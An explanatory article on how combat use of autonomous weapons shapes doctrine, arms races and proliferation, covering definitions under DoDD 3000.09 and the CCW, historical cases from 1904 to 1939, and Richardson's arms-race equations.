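# How the combat use of autonomous weapons affects military doctrine, arms races and proliferation

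## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and how a war changes what other states do

Autonomous weapons can pick out and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Navies have carried such guns for decades, and Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and attacks radars by itself, dates from the early 1990s. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, jamming cut the radio links between drones and their pilots, and both armies began to give parts of the pilot's work to software. Other states watch such wars closely and may respond by rewriting their military manuals, changing what they buy, building up against a rival or acquiring the same weapons. Some would have done so without the war, so the main difficulty in studying the subject is separating the effect of the fighting from other causes.

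### A definition by function

Governments and campaigners mostly define these weapons by what they do. The usual reference point is *DoDD 3000.09* ("Autonomy in weapon systems", 2023), a U.S. Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means attacking it. The definition doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and a purely mechanical device can meet it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view, since the International Committee of the Red Cross and many scholars share it, but argues that it is too broad. It covers anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar signals), missile interceptors and even landmines,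 though the directive explicitly excludes mines.

An operator steers a remote-controlled weapon from a distance and decides when it strikes. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, but a person has chosen the target or the "specific target group". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that selects targets and fires on its own, while an operator watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to the popular phrase "human in the loop", supervised weapons to "human on the loop" and fully autonomous weapons to "human out of the loop".

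Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on the meaning of "specific target group". Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 revision (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). It still leaves gaps. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026), Noah Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear from the text whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

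A ship's automatic gun, such as the American Phalanx, finds incoming missiles with its own radar and fires at them. The crew switch it on and can stop it, but it does not need their approval to fire, so it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases against missiles and other objects.

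The Harpy is more autonomous. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Its users decide where it will search, and the munition selects the radar to attack. Tan calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because "any enemy radar in this area" is a class of targets and not a specific group.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the pilot steers by its camera, is remote-controlled as long as the pilot flies it all the way. Many now carry terminal guidance, software that takes over for the last stretch after the pilot has marked a vehicle. The directive lists this function under semi-autonomous weapons. The same drone would count as autonomous if its software lost the marked vehicle and then searched for another of the same type.

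Then there is software that assigns targets, which neither flies nor explodes, and which fits the scale badly.

A machine's place on the scale can also depend on how people set it up. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of the Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. The American definitions do not quite settle such cases, because a weapon may meet both. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has selected. The Pentagon handles this in practice by requiring a review of any weapon with an autonomous mode, apart from the exempted defences.

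In September 2026, the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed a working characterisation. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. On that reading, a drone that could attack on its own counts as autonomous even if its crew always approve the shot, unless the need for approval is built into the machine. Two careful observers could therefore report different numbers of autonomous weapons in the same battle.

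### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

Orchestration software combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. Ukraine's Delta system and the American Maven Smart System each do part of this. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, and how the directive should treat such software came into dispute.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), want the definition to include command software. They start from the directive's test, which concerns the human's role in targeting, not the hardware. If a program merges the sensor feeds, picks the target and decides when to strike and with what, then the program selects and engages the target, and the drone only carries out the order. A rule that covers only the drone exempts the lethal decision from testing and accountability requirements.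 They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether inside a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets unaided.

The case for separating autonomous weapons from decision-support software predates the memorandum. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that an autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision, while support software informs a person who then makes one. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, the error leads directly to an attack, whereas the same error by support software causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Remedies for the weapon therefore include limits on area, duration and types of target, while those for the software depend on whether users can challenge its output and whether they fall into automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine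 over one's own judgement. American commanders describe their practice in similar terms. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, who promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Bondar and Mande write that orchestration software will "soon" select and engage targets without a human, conceding that it generally does not do so yet. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the distinction blurs once software has a direct connection to a weapon. The classification depends on what happens between the program's output and the shot. Software that only displays its output on a screen does not meet the present definition. If the output goes straight to a launcher that fires without approval, the software and launcher together meet the definition,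 and no new wording is necessary. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* of December 2025 supports this reading, since it describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components.

A weapon is harder to classify when human approval has become a formality. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A person may still approve every strike at that pace, but neither the American nor the Geneva wording specifies how much thought must go into an approval.

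Lawmakers could regulate decision-support software without calling it a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover programs that recommend targets or rank courses of action. A House defence bill would close that gap by having the Pentagon write rules for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026). This seems better than broadening the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, which already covers so much that, as Lundgren and Wood observe, a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda could arguably meet it. Broadening it further would make it less useful for the weapons that everyone agrees it covers.

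### Five routes from one war to other states

Doctrine is an armed force's stated principles for how it will fight, which guide its training, organisation and purchases. Procurement is the purchasing process, from the first development contract to delivery. An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up or improve their weapons in response to each other, faster than ordinary modernisation would explain. Proliferation means that more states and armed groups acquire a weapon, its parts, its software or the skill to use it.

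Doctrinal change, arms races and proliferation can occur separately. An army may rewrite its doctrine and buy nothing new, or buy thousands of drones without any rival responding. A weapon may spread only among allies. Showing that an arms race exists requires evidence from both sides that each is reacting to the other, which is what mathematical models of arms races try to capture.

A combat trial is the use of a new weapon in a real war, whether or not anyone meant it as a test. Combat trials affect military doctrine, arms races and proliferation in five ways. The most obvious is that they show how well a weapon performs and what it costs to use beyond its purchase price. For drones, much of that expense is the crew. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind one FPV drone hitting one target in Ukraine: a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare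 feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

The enemy learns from the same events and adapts, whether by jamming, hiding, putting out decoys or copying the weapon. Russian military theorists repeatedly named Delta as a clear Ukrainian advantage, and Moscow began building an equivalent called Svod. When the enemy finds a countermeasure, the original users have to change their weapon in response. A third country sees the weapon at one point in this exchange, and by the time it has bought a copy, both sides have adapted further.

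The demonstration effect is the change in observers' beliefs, plans or purchases after they see a weapon used in combat. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a Senate committee that Ukraine's Delta system ties every drone, sensor and shooting platform into a single network, which Bondar and Mande contrast with the fragmented American systems. Such testimony shows that officials cite the war in their arguments, but not necessarily that it changed their views, since an official asking for money has reason to cite any war that helps the case.

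Weapons makers gain buyers and data when their products are used in war. A combat record helps sell any weapon. Data matter more for autonomous weapons than they did for earlier ones, because AI needs relevant examples to work reliably and, as Blanchard and Bruun note, tends to fail in conditions it wasn't designed for. Film of real tanks under real camouflage can improve target-recognition software that the maker then sells elsewhere, while a firm with no access to a war has to find a substitute for such data.

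Finally, once one state has used a weapon and suffered little for it, others find it easier to justify doing the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. But use can also prompt restraint. The House proposal on targeting software came just after Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. The analyst Bryan Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had used a lot of AI decision-support software to plan strikes in that campaign.

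### Why a test range is no substitute

Armies test these weapons, and the American rules are demanding. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, false signals, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The last is hard to test for, because testers can stage only the countermeasures they have thought of. A real enemy tries others, at scale and for months, and changes methods whenever one stops working. The Pentagon seems to accept this limit, since it also requires monitoring after fielding and software that engineers can reprogram quickly. Scharre notes that the 2023 text requires tests to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, where the 2012 text required them to "ensure" it.

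Other states also have trouble judging a weapon from its tests, however good the tests are, because they rarely see a rival's trials and have good reason to doubt what a manufacturer says about its own. Combat is harder to conceal, and the seller does not choose the conditions.

Combat evidence also has faults. Both sides conceal losses and exaggerate successes, nobody can repeat an engagement with one factor changed, and the terrain and enemy may be very different from those the observer will face. Test ranges are better for finding out why a weapon missed. Bondar and Mande warn that Russia learns from every engagement, but they still recommend that the United States experiment with autonomy in its own exercises before the next war.

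### The problem of showing cause

If a state buys autonomous drones a year after a war in which such drones did well, the war may have caused the purchase. But the drones may also have become cheaper, a rival may have been arming anyway, or the order may have been in the budget before the war began. Nobody can observe what the same state would have done without the war.

The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 shows that timing alone is not enough to attribute a policy change to a war. The revision appeared eleven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon release reprinted by ASDNews, gives three reasons for it: advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and changes in the security environment. Only the last could include Ukraine, and it could as easily mean China. Scharre, in notes on the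 text, traces particular changes to the division of a Pentagon office in 2018, the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 and the rise of deep learning after 2012.

American efforts to connect sensors and weapons pose the same difficulty. The Navy's Project Overmatch and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System both began before 2022, so Delta's success cannot have started them, though it may have brought them money or urgency. To judge the war's effect on an existing programme, we need to know whether its size, speed or design changed after the war began, and whether that change went beyond its earlier plans.

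Some evidence of a war's influence is much stronger than timing. A buyer may copy a feature whose value only the fighting had revealed, or internal documents may cite a particular engagement as the reason for a decision. It also helps to compare states that had similar threats and budgets but paid different amounts of attention to the war. Svod is a good example of the first kind of evidence, since Russian writers identified Delta's advantage before the Russian equivalent appeared. But Russia was fighting an army that used Delta, so it had strong reasons to learn quickly. The link between the fighting and later purchases is usually weaker for states that only watched, and a minister's speech praising Ukrainian drones is poor evidence that the war changed what the ministry bought.

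## From 1904 to 1939: new weapons tried in war, and the lessons armies took from them

Historians can trace cause more easily in older wars, because they can read what officers wrote at the time and check it against the next war. Between 1904 and 1939 armies fought with machine guns, poison gas, tanks and modern aircraft while other armies watched. The cases below are evidence about how armies learn and copy, but they provide little evidence about autonomy because people aimed or released all of these weapons.

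### Manchuria, 1904–05

Both sides in the Russo-Japanese War had trenches, barbed wire, quick-firing artillery and machine guns. The Japanese also used indirect fire. They hid their heavy guns and used forward observers who could see the target to correct the aim. Russian crews put their heavy guns on hilltops and aimed by sight. The Firearm Blog's *Clash of empires in the east*, a popular account, reports that the Japanese knocked out most of the Russian artillery within ten minutes in most engagements, which is probably an oversimplification.

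Russia made no substantial changes after losing the war, according to The Diplomat's *Siege of Port Arthur* (2014). The other great powers had all sent observers, and historians disagree about what the observers learned. Wenger's *Lessons Not Learned* argues that the war already had the main features of the First World War, but that the many analysts who watched it from both sides failed to draw the necessary conclusions. The Diplomat is harsher and says most European observers chose the wrong lesson. Its example is the British observer Sir Ian Hamilton, who described war as the triumph "of one will over a weaker will" and thought a country's best defence was an army inspired by the idea of attack.

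Staff officers studied the observers' reports in great detail, so HistoryNet calls it laughable to suppose that the generals missed the lessons. About a year after the war, General Sir John French, who would command the British army in France in 1914, expected future wars to be stationary and dominated by firepower, with movement possible only in the dark. John Pershing, an American observer, wrote that the day of officers rushing forward and waving their hats was over.

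The facts of the war of 1904–05 did not make clear how armies should respond. Japanese infantry had attacked machine guns and trenches, lost a great many men and won. An officer could fairly conclude that firepower had made attacks deadlier but that the army with the stronger will would still succeed. This conclusion also suited armies that already prized the attack. Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general, examined in a 2006 study why armies had not built the lessons of the war into their plans. Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For* concludes from his study that technology and threats only partly determine how an army modernises.

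In 1914 infantry attacks failed with enormous casualties, and the armies in France dug in. Nordlund (2013) warns against treating the earlier war, in hindsight, as a list of lessons not learned. The warning is fair, because an army that fully accepted the power of the defence would still have needed a way to attack. Gas and tanks were both attempts to find one.

### Ypres, 1915

Germany tried chlorine first, near Ypres in Belgium. *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (Humphries and Maker, 2007) presents a translation of the German official history, which drew on army records that Allied air raids later destroyed. Its account of why Germany used gas is apologetic, as the editors point out, but it makes clear how little the high command expected. General Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the General Staff, wanted to find out whether the weapon worked, and he needed some activity in the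 west to hide the movement of troops east to Galicia. He told the army near Ypres not to aim for too distant an objective. The high command refused to use gas in the Galician offensive itself because it did not want the timing to depend on so unreliable a weapon.

On 22 April 1915, German troops waited from dawn until late afternoon for a favourable wind, then released chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front, against French territorial and Algerian troops. One German division reached its objective 40 minutes later without meeting resistance. By evening the attackers had taken about 1,800 prisoners, 51 guns and some 70 machine guns, and the Allies no longer had a continuous line between the Yser Canal and the village of St Julien. The Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare* puts the French losses from gas at about 1,000 dead and 2,000 with symptoms of poisoning.

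Apart from units of one reserve division, the German Fourth Army had no larger force to send through the gap. Its commander, encouraged by the first day, ordered an advance towards the town of Poperinghe, well behind the Allied line, but the high command told him that Poperinghe was not an objective. The historian Stuart Robson explains that the attack was an experiment that covered the withdrawal of eleven divisions, and that Germany meant to stay on the defensive in the west. Two days after the first release, Canadians with improvised protection gave up only a little ground in a second gas attack. On 2 May the gas had a negligible effect on troops with simple masks.

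Falkenhayn withheld the reserves because gas was an unproven weapon, and he later regretted that they had not been ready. The enemy had masks by the time gas had been shown to work.

According to the historian Simon Jones, the Germans had believed that the Allies lacked the chemical industry to retaliate with gas. Some German officers expected retaliation. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the prevailing westerly winds would favour the Allies, and Rudolf Binding wrote in his diary that "the entire world will rage about it first and then imitate us".

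Britain issued 2.5 million protective hoods in June and prepared its own attack. On 25 September, at Loos in northern France, it used the German method of releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting it drift, as 1914-1918-Online's *Gas Warfare* describes. General Sir Douglas Haig had insisted that the attack not go ahead without gas. The British had copied the equipment in five months but had not learned to use it well. The air was almost still, and although the cloud helped the divisions on the right, elsewhere it hung about the British trenches. Over three days, the army's own gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven.

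The wind favoured the British, as Rupprecht had expected, and over the whole war they launched about 150 of the 220 gas-cloud attacks, while the Germans launched only 50. Both sides moved on to gas shells, which by the armistice made up about half of the ammunition that German artillery fired and a quarter of what the British fired. Charles Foulkes, who ran the British gas service, insisted that gas had changed the whole character of warfare, but the historian L. F. Haber judged it a failure because respirators reduced its effects. Armies had spent heavily on a weapon of doubtful value, largely because the enemy had it too. In the Second World War the main powers in Europe stockpiled gas but did not use it against each other, possibly because of the 1925 ban on its use or fear of retaliation.

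### Flers and Cambrai, 1916–17

Britain developed the tank in secret and first used it on 15 September 1916 around the village of Flers, late in the Battle of the Somme. Haig, who commanded the British army in France, overruled staff officers who wanted to hold back the army's 49 tanks until there were enough for a mass attack. The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* counts 32 that reached the start line and 18 that went into action, the others having broken down or got stuck in shell holes and trenches. Jankowski, in *The first tanks and the Battle of Somme*, also says 18 took part effectively. Kennedy (2016), in *Tanks and Tank Warfare*, has 31 crossing the German lines, which is hard to reconcile with only 18 going into action.

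A Mark I tank weighed about 28 tons and moved at no more than four miles an hour. Some crews lost their way and fired on their own infantry. Other tanks flattened wire and frightened the defenders, and one drove up the main street of Flers, firing sideways, with cheering troops behind it. The British took Flers and Courcelette and advanced about 2.3 kilometres. They did not achieve a breakthrough, but Haig was satisfied and, according to The Tank Museum, asked for "as many more tanks as you can". The high command ordered another 1,000.

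German officers questioned a captured crewman and translated a lost diary, and within a week Berlin had a general description of the tank and a reasonably accurate sketch, according to Weapons and Warfare. The Tank Museum's *German Responses to the Tank* is more critical of the sketches, but it lists a substantial response: 50 anti-tank batteries of six field guns each, more armour-piercing bullets, wider trenches in the new Hindenburg Line and design work on a German tank. On 2 October the German First Army, which had faced the attack, recommended that Germany build its own tanks. But Erich Ludendorff, who by then directed the German war effort with Paul von Hindenburg, preferred to spend scarce resources on motor transport, according to Roads to the Great War's *The German Response to Success of Tanks* (2014).

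The Germans then became less worried about tanks. In April 1917 they captured a British Mark II at Bullecourt and found that armour-piercing bullets reliably went through it. The Tank Museum explains that this tank had no armour and that the Germans never learned this. Five days after its capture, France sent its first tanks into battle and lost 76 out of 132. Germany scaled back its own tank programme and disbanded several of its anti-tank batteries.

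On 20 November 1917 the British attacked at Cambrai with massed Mark IV tanks (360 in Jankowski's count, over 400 in Kennedy's), infantry, aircraft and an artillery plan that achieved complete surprise. They advanced up to eight kilometres into the German defences with a fraction of the usual casualties. But like the Germans at Ypres, they had not planned properly for reserves to follow, and a counterattack wiped out most of the gains. Weapons and Warfare's *Tank Shock 1916* (2015) adds that the Germans captured more than a hundred tanks, and that truck-mounted anti-aircraft guns were particularly useful against the tanks.

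By 1918 the German command understood what massed tanks could do, but it was too late to catch up. Germany completed only 20 of its own A7V tanks and relied heavily on captured ones. At the armistice Germany had 45 tanks in the front line against the Allies' 3,500.

People have argued ever since about whether Haig was right to use so few tanks so early. Churchill, who had promoted the tank from the start, thought Haig had thrown away a secret weapon. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart called it the premature use of an immature instrument. According to the National Army Museum, some tank officers also came to feel that the army had sent too few machines and hastily trained men. Haig's defenders answer that nobody yet knew how to use tanks or could have found out without fighting. McEwen (2011), in *A useful accessory to the infantry, but nothing more*, questions whether Flers was a failure.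 Working from war diaries and accounts by Canadian, British and New Zealand infantry, he finds that the tanks largely did what their commanders had asked of them, which was to support the infantry.

History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916* sets out a further defence, that the tanks' poor showing on the Somme made the German command complacent and delayed Germany's own tanks. Jankowski agrees about the complacency. This is probably true, but it does little to justify the decision, since Haig could not have counted on the enemy to misread the evidence.

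### Surprise against learning

An army with a new weapon can wait until it has large numbers and then strike an enemy who has no defence, or it can use the first few at once and learn what goes wrong, though the enemy will learn this too. The better choice depends on which side will learn faster.

Defenders adapted quickly to gas. A cloth pad soaked in chemicals gave some protection against chlorine, and soldiers could have one within days, so Germany's limited trial lost most of the advantage of surprise. A German attack with full reserves behind it might have achieved much more, but no commander would willingly have staked an offensive on an untested weapon that needed the right wind.

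Tanks were different because the means of stopping them already existed. German gunners destroyed some at Flers with ordinary artillery. Secrecy therefore protected the British less than it had protected the Germans at Ypres, and the British had far more to learn, above all how to coordinate slow, unreliable machines with infantry and artillery. Both points favour trying tanks early. So does Cambrai, where the British achieved surprise fourteen months after they had revealed the tank. The Germans knew about tanks by then but did not expect so many there without a long bombardment first.

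France's first use of tanks suggests that the British would not have learned much by watching another army go first. France had seven months to study its ally's experience and still lost more than half its tanks on the first day, which Kennedy attributes to poor planning and difficult terrain.

Armies copied these weapons unevenly. Britain copied the gas attack in five months, although its chemical industry was much weaker than Germany's. Germany needed about eighteen months to put its own tanks into battle and then had very few. Kennedy says Germany could not justify committing scarce men and materials to a machine that performed so poorly. Ludendorff's preferences and the false reassurance of 1917 also contributed. A rival that had seen a weapon succeed and had an urgent need could therefore still decide against copying it.

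### Spain, 1936–39

Germany and Italy sent forces to help General Franco overthrow the Spanish Republic, and the Soviet Union sent tanks, aircraft and advisers to defend it. Searle, a military historian, describes a broad consensus that the Germans learned the key lessons of the Spanish Civil War and the Soviets did not. The case that the Germans learned them is strongest for air warfare.

Rehman (2026), in *A Little World War*, reports that between 17,000 and 19,000 Germans passed through the Condor Legion, Germany's force in Spain, though never more than 6,000 were there at once. Pilots often stayed for nine to twelve months, then went home to pass on what they had learned. The legion used 27 types of aircraft. At first its fighters flew in tight groups of three, which left them vulnerable to fast Soviet monoplanes, so the Germans changed to a loose formation of two pairs. They also practised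 close air support, bombing enemy troops near their own, and used it in Poland in 1939.

It is less certain that Germany went to Spain to test its weapons. Hermann Göring, who had commanded the air force, said at his Nuremberg trial that he had wanted "to test my young Luftwaffe", but he was speaking ten years later and in his own defence. Weapons and Warfare calls the widely held view that Germany went there to test weapons a myth, and says that the German high command explicitly found little to learn from Spain. Even so, the air force could have learned a good deal, and the rotation of crews and the number of aircraft types look like deliberate experiment, whatever the original motive.

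On the ground, the Germans found that their small Panzer I, armed only with machine guns, could not fight the Soviet T-26, which had a 45 mm cannon. According to Rehman, this sped up work on heavier tanks and strengthened the army's belief that tanks had to work with infantry and artillery. The Germans had believed this before the war and, like other armies, found support in Spain for their existing views. Their view of tanks turned out to be right in 1940.

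The Soviet Union drew good technical conclusions from the Spanish Civil War. The thin armour and weak guns of the tanks used there influenced the design of the T-34, one of the best tanks of the Second World War. Soviet observers also reported correctly that tanks scattered among the infantry suffered heavy losses and achieved little. Yet in November 1939 the Red Army decided to break up its large tank corps and distribute their units among the infantry.

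Rehman blames Stalin's purge for the disbanding of the Red Army's tank corps. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the leading advocate of large armoured formations, was shot in June 1937, and after that few officers dared to defend ideas associated with him. Another explanation is that Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, concluded from Spain and from fighting against Japan in 1938 and 1939 that the corps were too cumbersome to control. Both explanations could be true, but the timing suggests that fear was not the only cause. According to Military Review's *Pre-war structure of the auto-armored troops of the Red Army*, a commission formed in July 1939, two years after Tukhachevsky's death, still wanted to keep the corps, though without their motorised infantry, and a plan to disband them came only in October.

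The decision lasted only months. After German armoured divisions broke through in France in May 1940, the Red Army began to build new corps much larger than the old ones. Military Review's *Iron fist of the Red Army. Mechanized buildings* gives the plan as eight mechanised corps and 18 tank divisions, with 1,031 tanks in each full-strength corps. The Soviet leaders had now reorganised their tanks in opposite directions after watching two wars in four years. The new formations were far from ready when Germany invaded in June 1941.

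Italy sent far more men to Spain than Germany did, over 80,000, but learned less. Whole divisions stayed there for long periods, so their experience did not spread through the army. At Guadalajara in 1937, Republican troops and Soviet-flown aircraft stopped an Italian motorised advance that had bogged down in mud. Rehman writes that Italian officers sometimes reported such failures, but that no staff analysed them systematically and the regime cared more about the propaganda value of its operations. Italian forces showed the same weaknesses in the Mediterranean in 1940 and 1941.

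Italy and Britain drew different conclusions about fighter aircraft from the same air battles in the Spanish Civil War. Italy's main fighter in Spain was the Fiat CR.32, an agile biplane. The Italian air force ordered monoplanes afterwards, but it also bought a new biplane, the CR.42, which entered service in 1939, when other major air forces were abandoning biplanes. Britain, which had no aircraft in the war, studied how the Italian, German and Soviet fighters had performed against each other. The results increased its confidence in two monoplanes it was already developing, the Hurricane and the Spitfire.

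### What a small war could not show

Many observers doubted that Spain had much to teach. J. F. C. Fuller, the British theorist of tank warfare, called it "mainly a war of untrained men" and saw little to learn from its tanks. American officers who favoured tanks objected that the hills, vineyards and villages were poor ground for them. The objection had merit, since the mountains ruled out the massed tank attacks of the Second World War, as The National Interest's *The Spanish Civil War* notes. Fuller also had reason to discount the evidence, because he believed in all-tank formations. Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* says he held that belief until he died in 1966, long after the fighting had shown that tanks did best in mixed formations.

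Other officers drew broad conclusions from these small battles. British observers correctly saw that Republican tanks were losing because they attacked in small groups, without proper artillery support or radios. The remedy was to give tanks the support they had lacked, but the War Office concluded that anti-tank guns now had the advantage and that armoured formations could achieve little in attack. French planners also took the losses as proof that a well-prepared defence could stop tanks, and they dismissed signs of successful rapid advances as peculiar to a civil war. In 1940 their army faced Germany's armoured divisions with a doctrine of tightly controlled, methodical battle.

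Bombing produced the opposite error, an exaggerated fear of attack. After German aircraft destroyed the Basque town of Guernica in April 1937, the British and French governments assumed that Germany was planning to destroy cities. The historian James Corum, whom Rehman quotes, points out that Guernica was a small town and that the German air force of 1937 could not have levelled a large city. Reports from Madrid suggested that fighters with adequate warning could make bombing much less effective, and other observers noted how well Spanish civilians held up. These findings attracted much less attention than the destruction. Harold Macmillan, later prime minister, recalled that people in 1938 thought of air warfare much as a later generation thought of nuclear war.

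Armies generally retained the technical lessons from Spain better than the tactical ones. Britain sped up its purchase of a new anti-tank gun, the two-pounder, and the Soviet and German armies improved their tanks, even where their ideas about how to use them were wrong. Weapons and Warfare finds the same split in the Red Army, which improved its tank technology but ignored or distorted many of the tactical lessons. A likely reason is that officers of any school can agree on whether a shell penetrates armour, although the Germans at Bullecourt were misled even about that. When a tank attack fails, officers can blame the machine, the crew, the ground or the plan, and each will tend to choose the explanation that leaves his own doctrine intact.

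## From 1919 to the 1990s: the mathematics of arms races

During the First World War, Britain copied German gas and Germany copied British tanks. States also respond to each other's weapons in peacetime, sometimes for decades. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in France during the war, tried to describe that process with equations. He had a first version of his theory printed in 1919. His main book on the subject, *Arms and Insecurity*, came out in 1960, seven years after he died, and most later mathematical work on arms races builds on it or criticizes it.

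### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the levels of armament of two rival countries, which researchers usually measure by annual military spending. Richardson wrote the way they change over time as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms level changes. The term ky stands for fear. The more arms the rival has, the faster the first country arms, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax stands for cost, which Richardson called fatigue. Arms are expensive to maintain, so a country that already has many is slower to add more. The constant g, which Richardson called grievance, covers every reason for arming that doesn't depend on the rival's present arms, such as an old territorial dispute. It is negative if goodwill outweighs resentment. The second equation works the same way for the other country, with l for its reaction,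 b for its fatigue and h for its grievance.

Both levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a and the second gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting the second into the first and solving for x gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

and by the same steps y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl). If both countries have grievances, the top of each fraction is positive, so the arms levels are positive only if ab is greater than kl.

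The countries return to this point after a disturbance if the same condition, ab > kl, holds. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The level at which the first country would stop arming rises by k/a, which raises the second country's stopping point by l/b times as much, so a full round of responses turns the original unit into kl/ab units. Each round is therefore smaller than the last when ab > kl, and the race dies away, but the rounds grow when kl > ab. Formally, small departures from the equilibrium grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two solutions for λ are real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl, so both are negative, and departures shrink, exactly when ab > kl.

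Two identical countries with k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10 meet the condition, since ab = 4 is greater than kl = 1, and each settles at an arms level of 10. If both start with no arms, they reach 6.3 after one unit of time and 9.5 after three. If k and l rise to 2.5 and the other values stay the same, kl is 6.25, which is greater than ab, and the arms levels grow without limit. Two countries that start at 10 then each have about 29 after one unit of time, 62 after two and 202 after four.

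A stable race can still be very expensive. With identical countries the equilibrium simplifies to g/(a − k), so the countries settle at 20 each when k rises from 1 to 1.5, and at 100 each when k reaches 1.9. An unstable race can also lead to disarmament. If k and l are 2.5 but goodwill replaces grievance, so that g = h = −10, there is a balance point at 20. The two countries arm without end if they start above it and disarm if they start below it. Richardson thought Europe had been near such a balance in 1907 and 1908, and that a slightly weaker arms race might have spared it the First World War, though few historians would accept this.

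The equations do not show when war breaks out. A critic, Professor Piaggio, objected that an infinite cost of armaments would more naturally mean bankruptcy than war. Richardson replied that no state was known to have gone bankrupt from an arms race, and that the strain could become so great that people felt war as a relief. He also said that x really stood for "threats minus co-operation", which military spending measured imperfectly. On this view trade between the rivals, as a form of co-operation, could slow a race. But he estimated that stopping the race of the 1930s would have required trade to grow two and a half times as fast as it had collapsed after 1929.

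In Richardson's model, governments react out of habit instead of making decisions. He knew he was describing what happens if people don't stop to think. The model also keeps the strength of the reaction, k, constant, but a war that shows a rival's weapon works could raise it within months. Finally, the equations treat all arms alike, so a fortress counts the same as a bomber of equal cost.

### What delay does

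Richardson's countries respond at once. Real ones need time to gather intelligence, argue over budgets and build factories. Hill, perhaps the first to add such a lag to the model, let each country react to the arms levels of some time ago, both its rival's and its own. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, reworked Hill's calculation and found that he had overestimated the tolerable delay by a factor of three. Even if ab > kl, the equilibrium is stable only when the delay is shorter than

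π [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / 4(ab − kl)

For the two countries that settled at 10, this limit is π/6, or about 0.52. If the unit of time is a year, a delay of a little over six months is enough to upset a race that would otherwise have settled down. The limit is longer when the countries react more slowly. If every k, l, a and b were a tenth as large, it would be about five years.

This happens for much the same reason that people overshoot when adjusting a shower whose water takes a while to change temperature. They keep turning the tap until the water feels right, by which time they have turned it too far, and then they overcorrect the other way. In the example, the gap between the two countries closes three times as fast as their common level settles, and a faster correction is easier to overshoot. So just past the limit, the gap starts to swing back and forth, putting each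 country ahead in turn.

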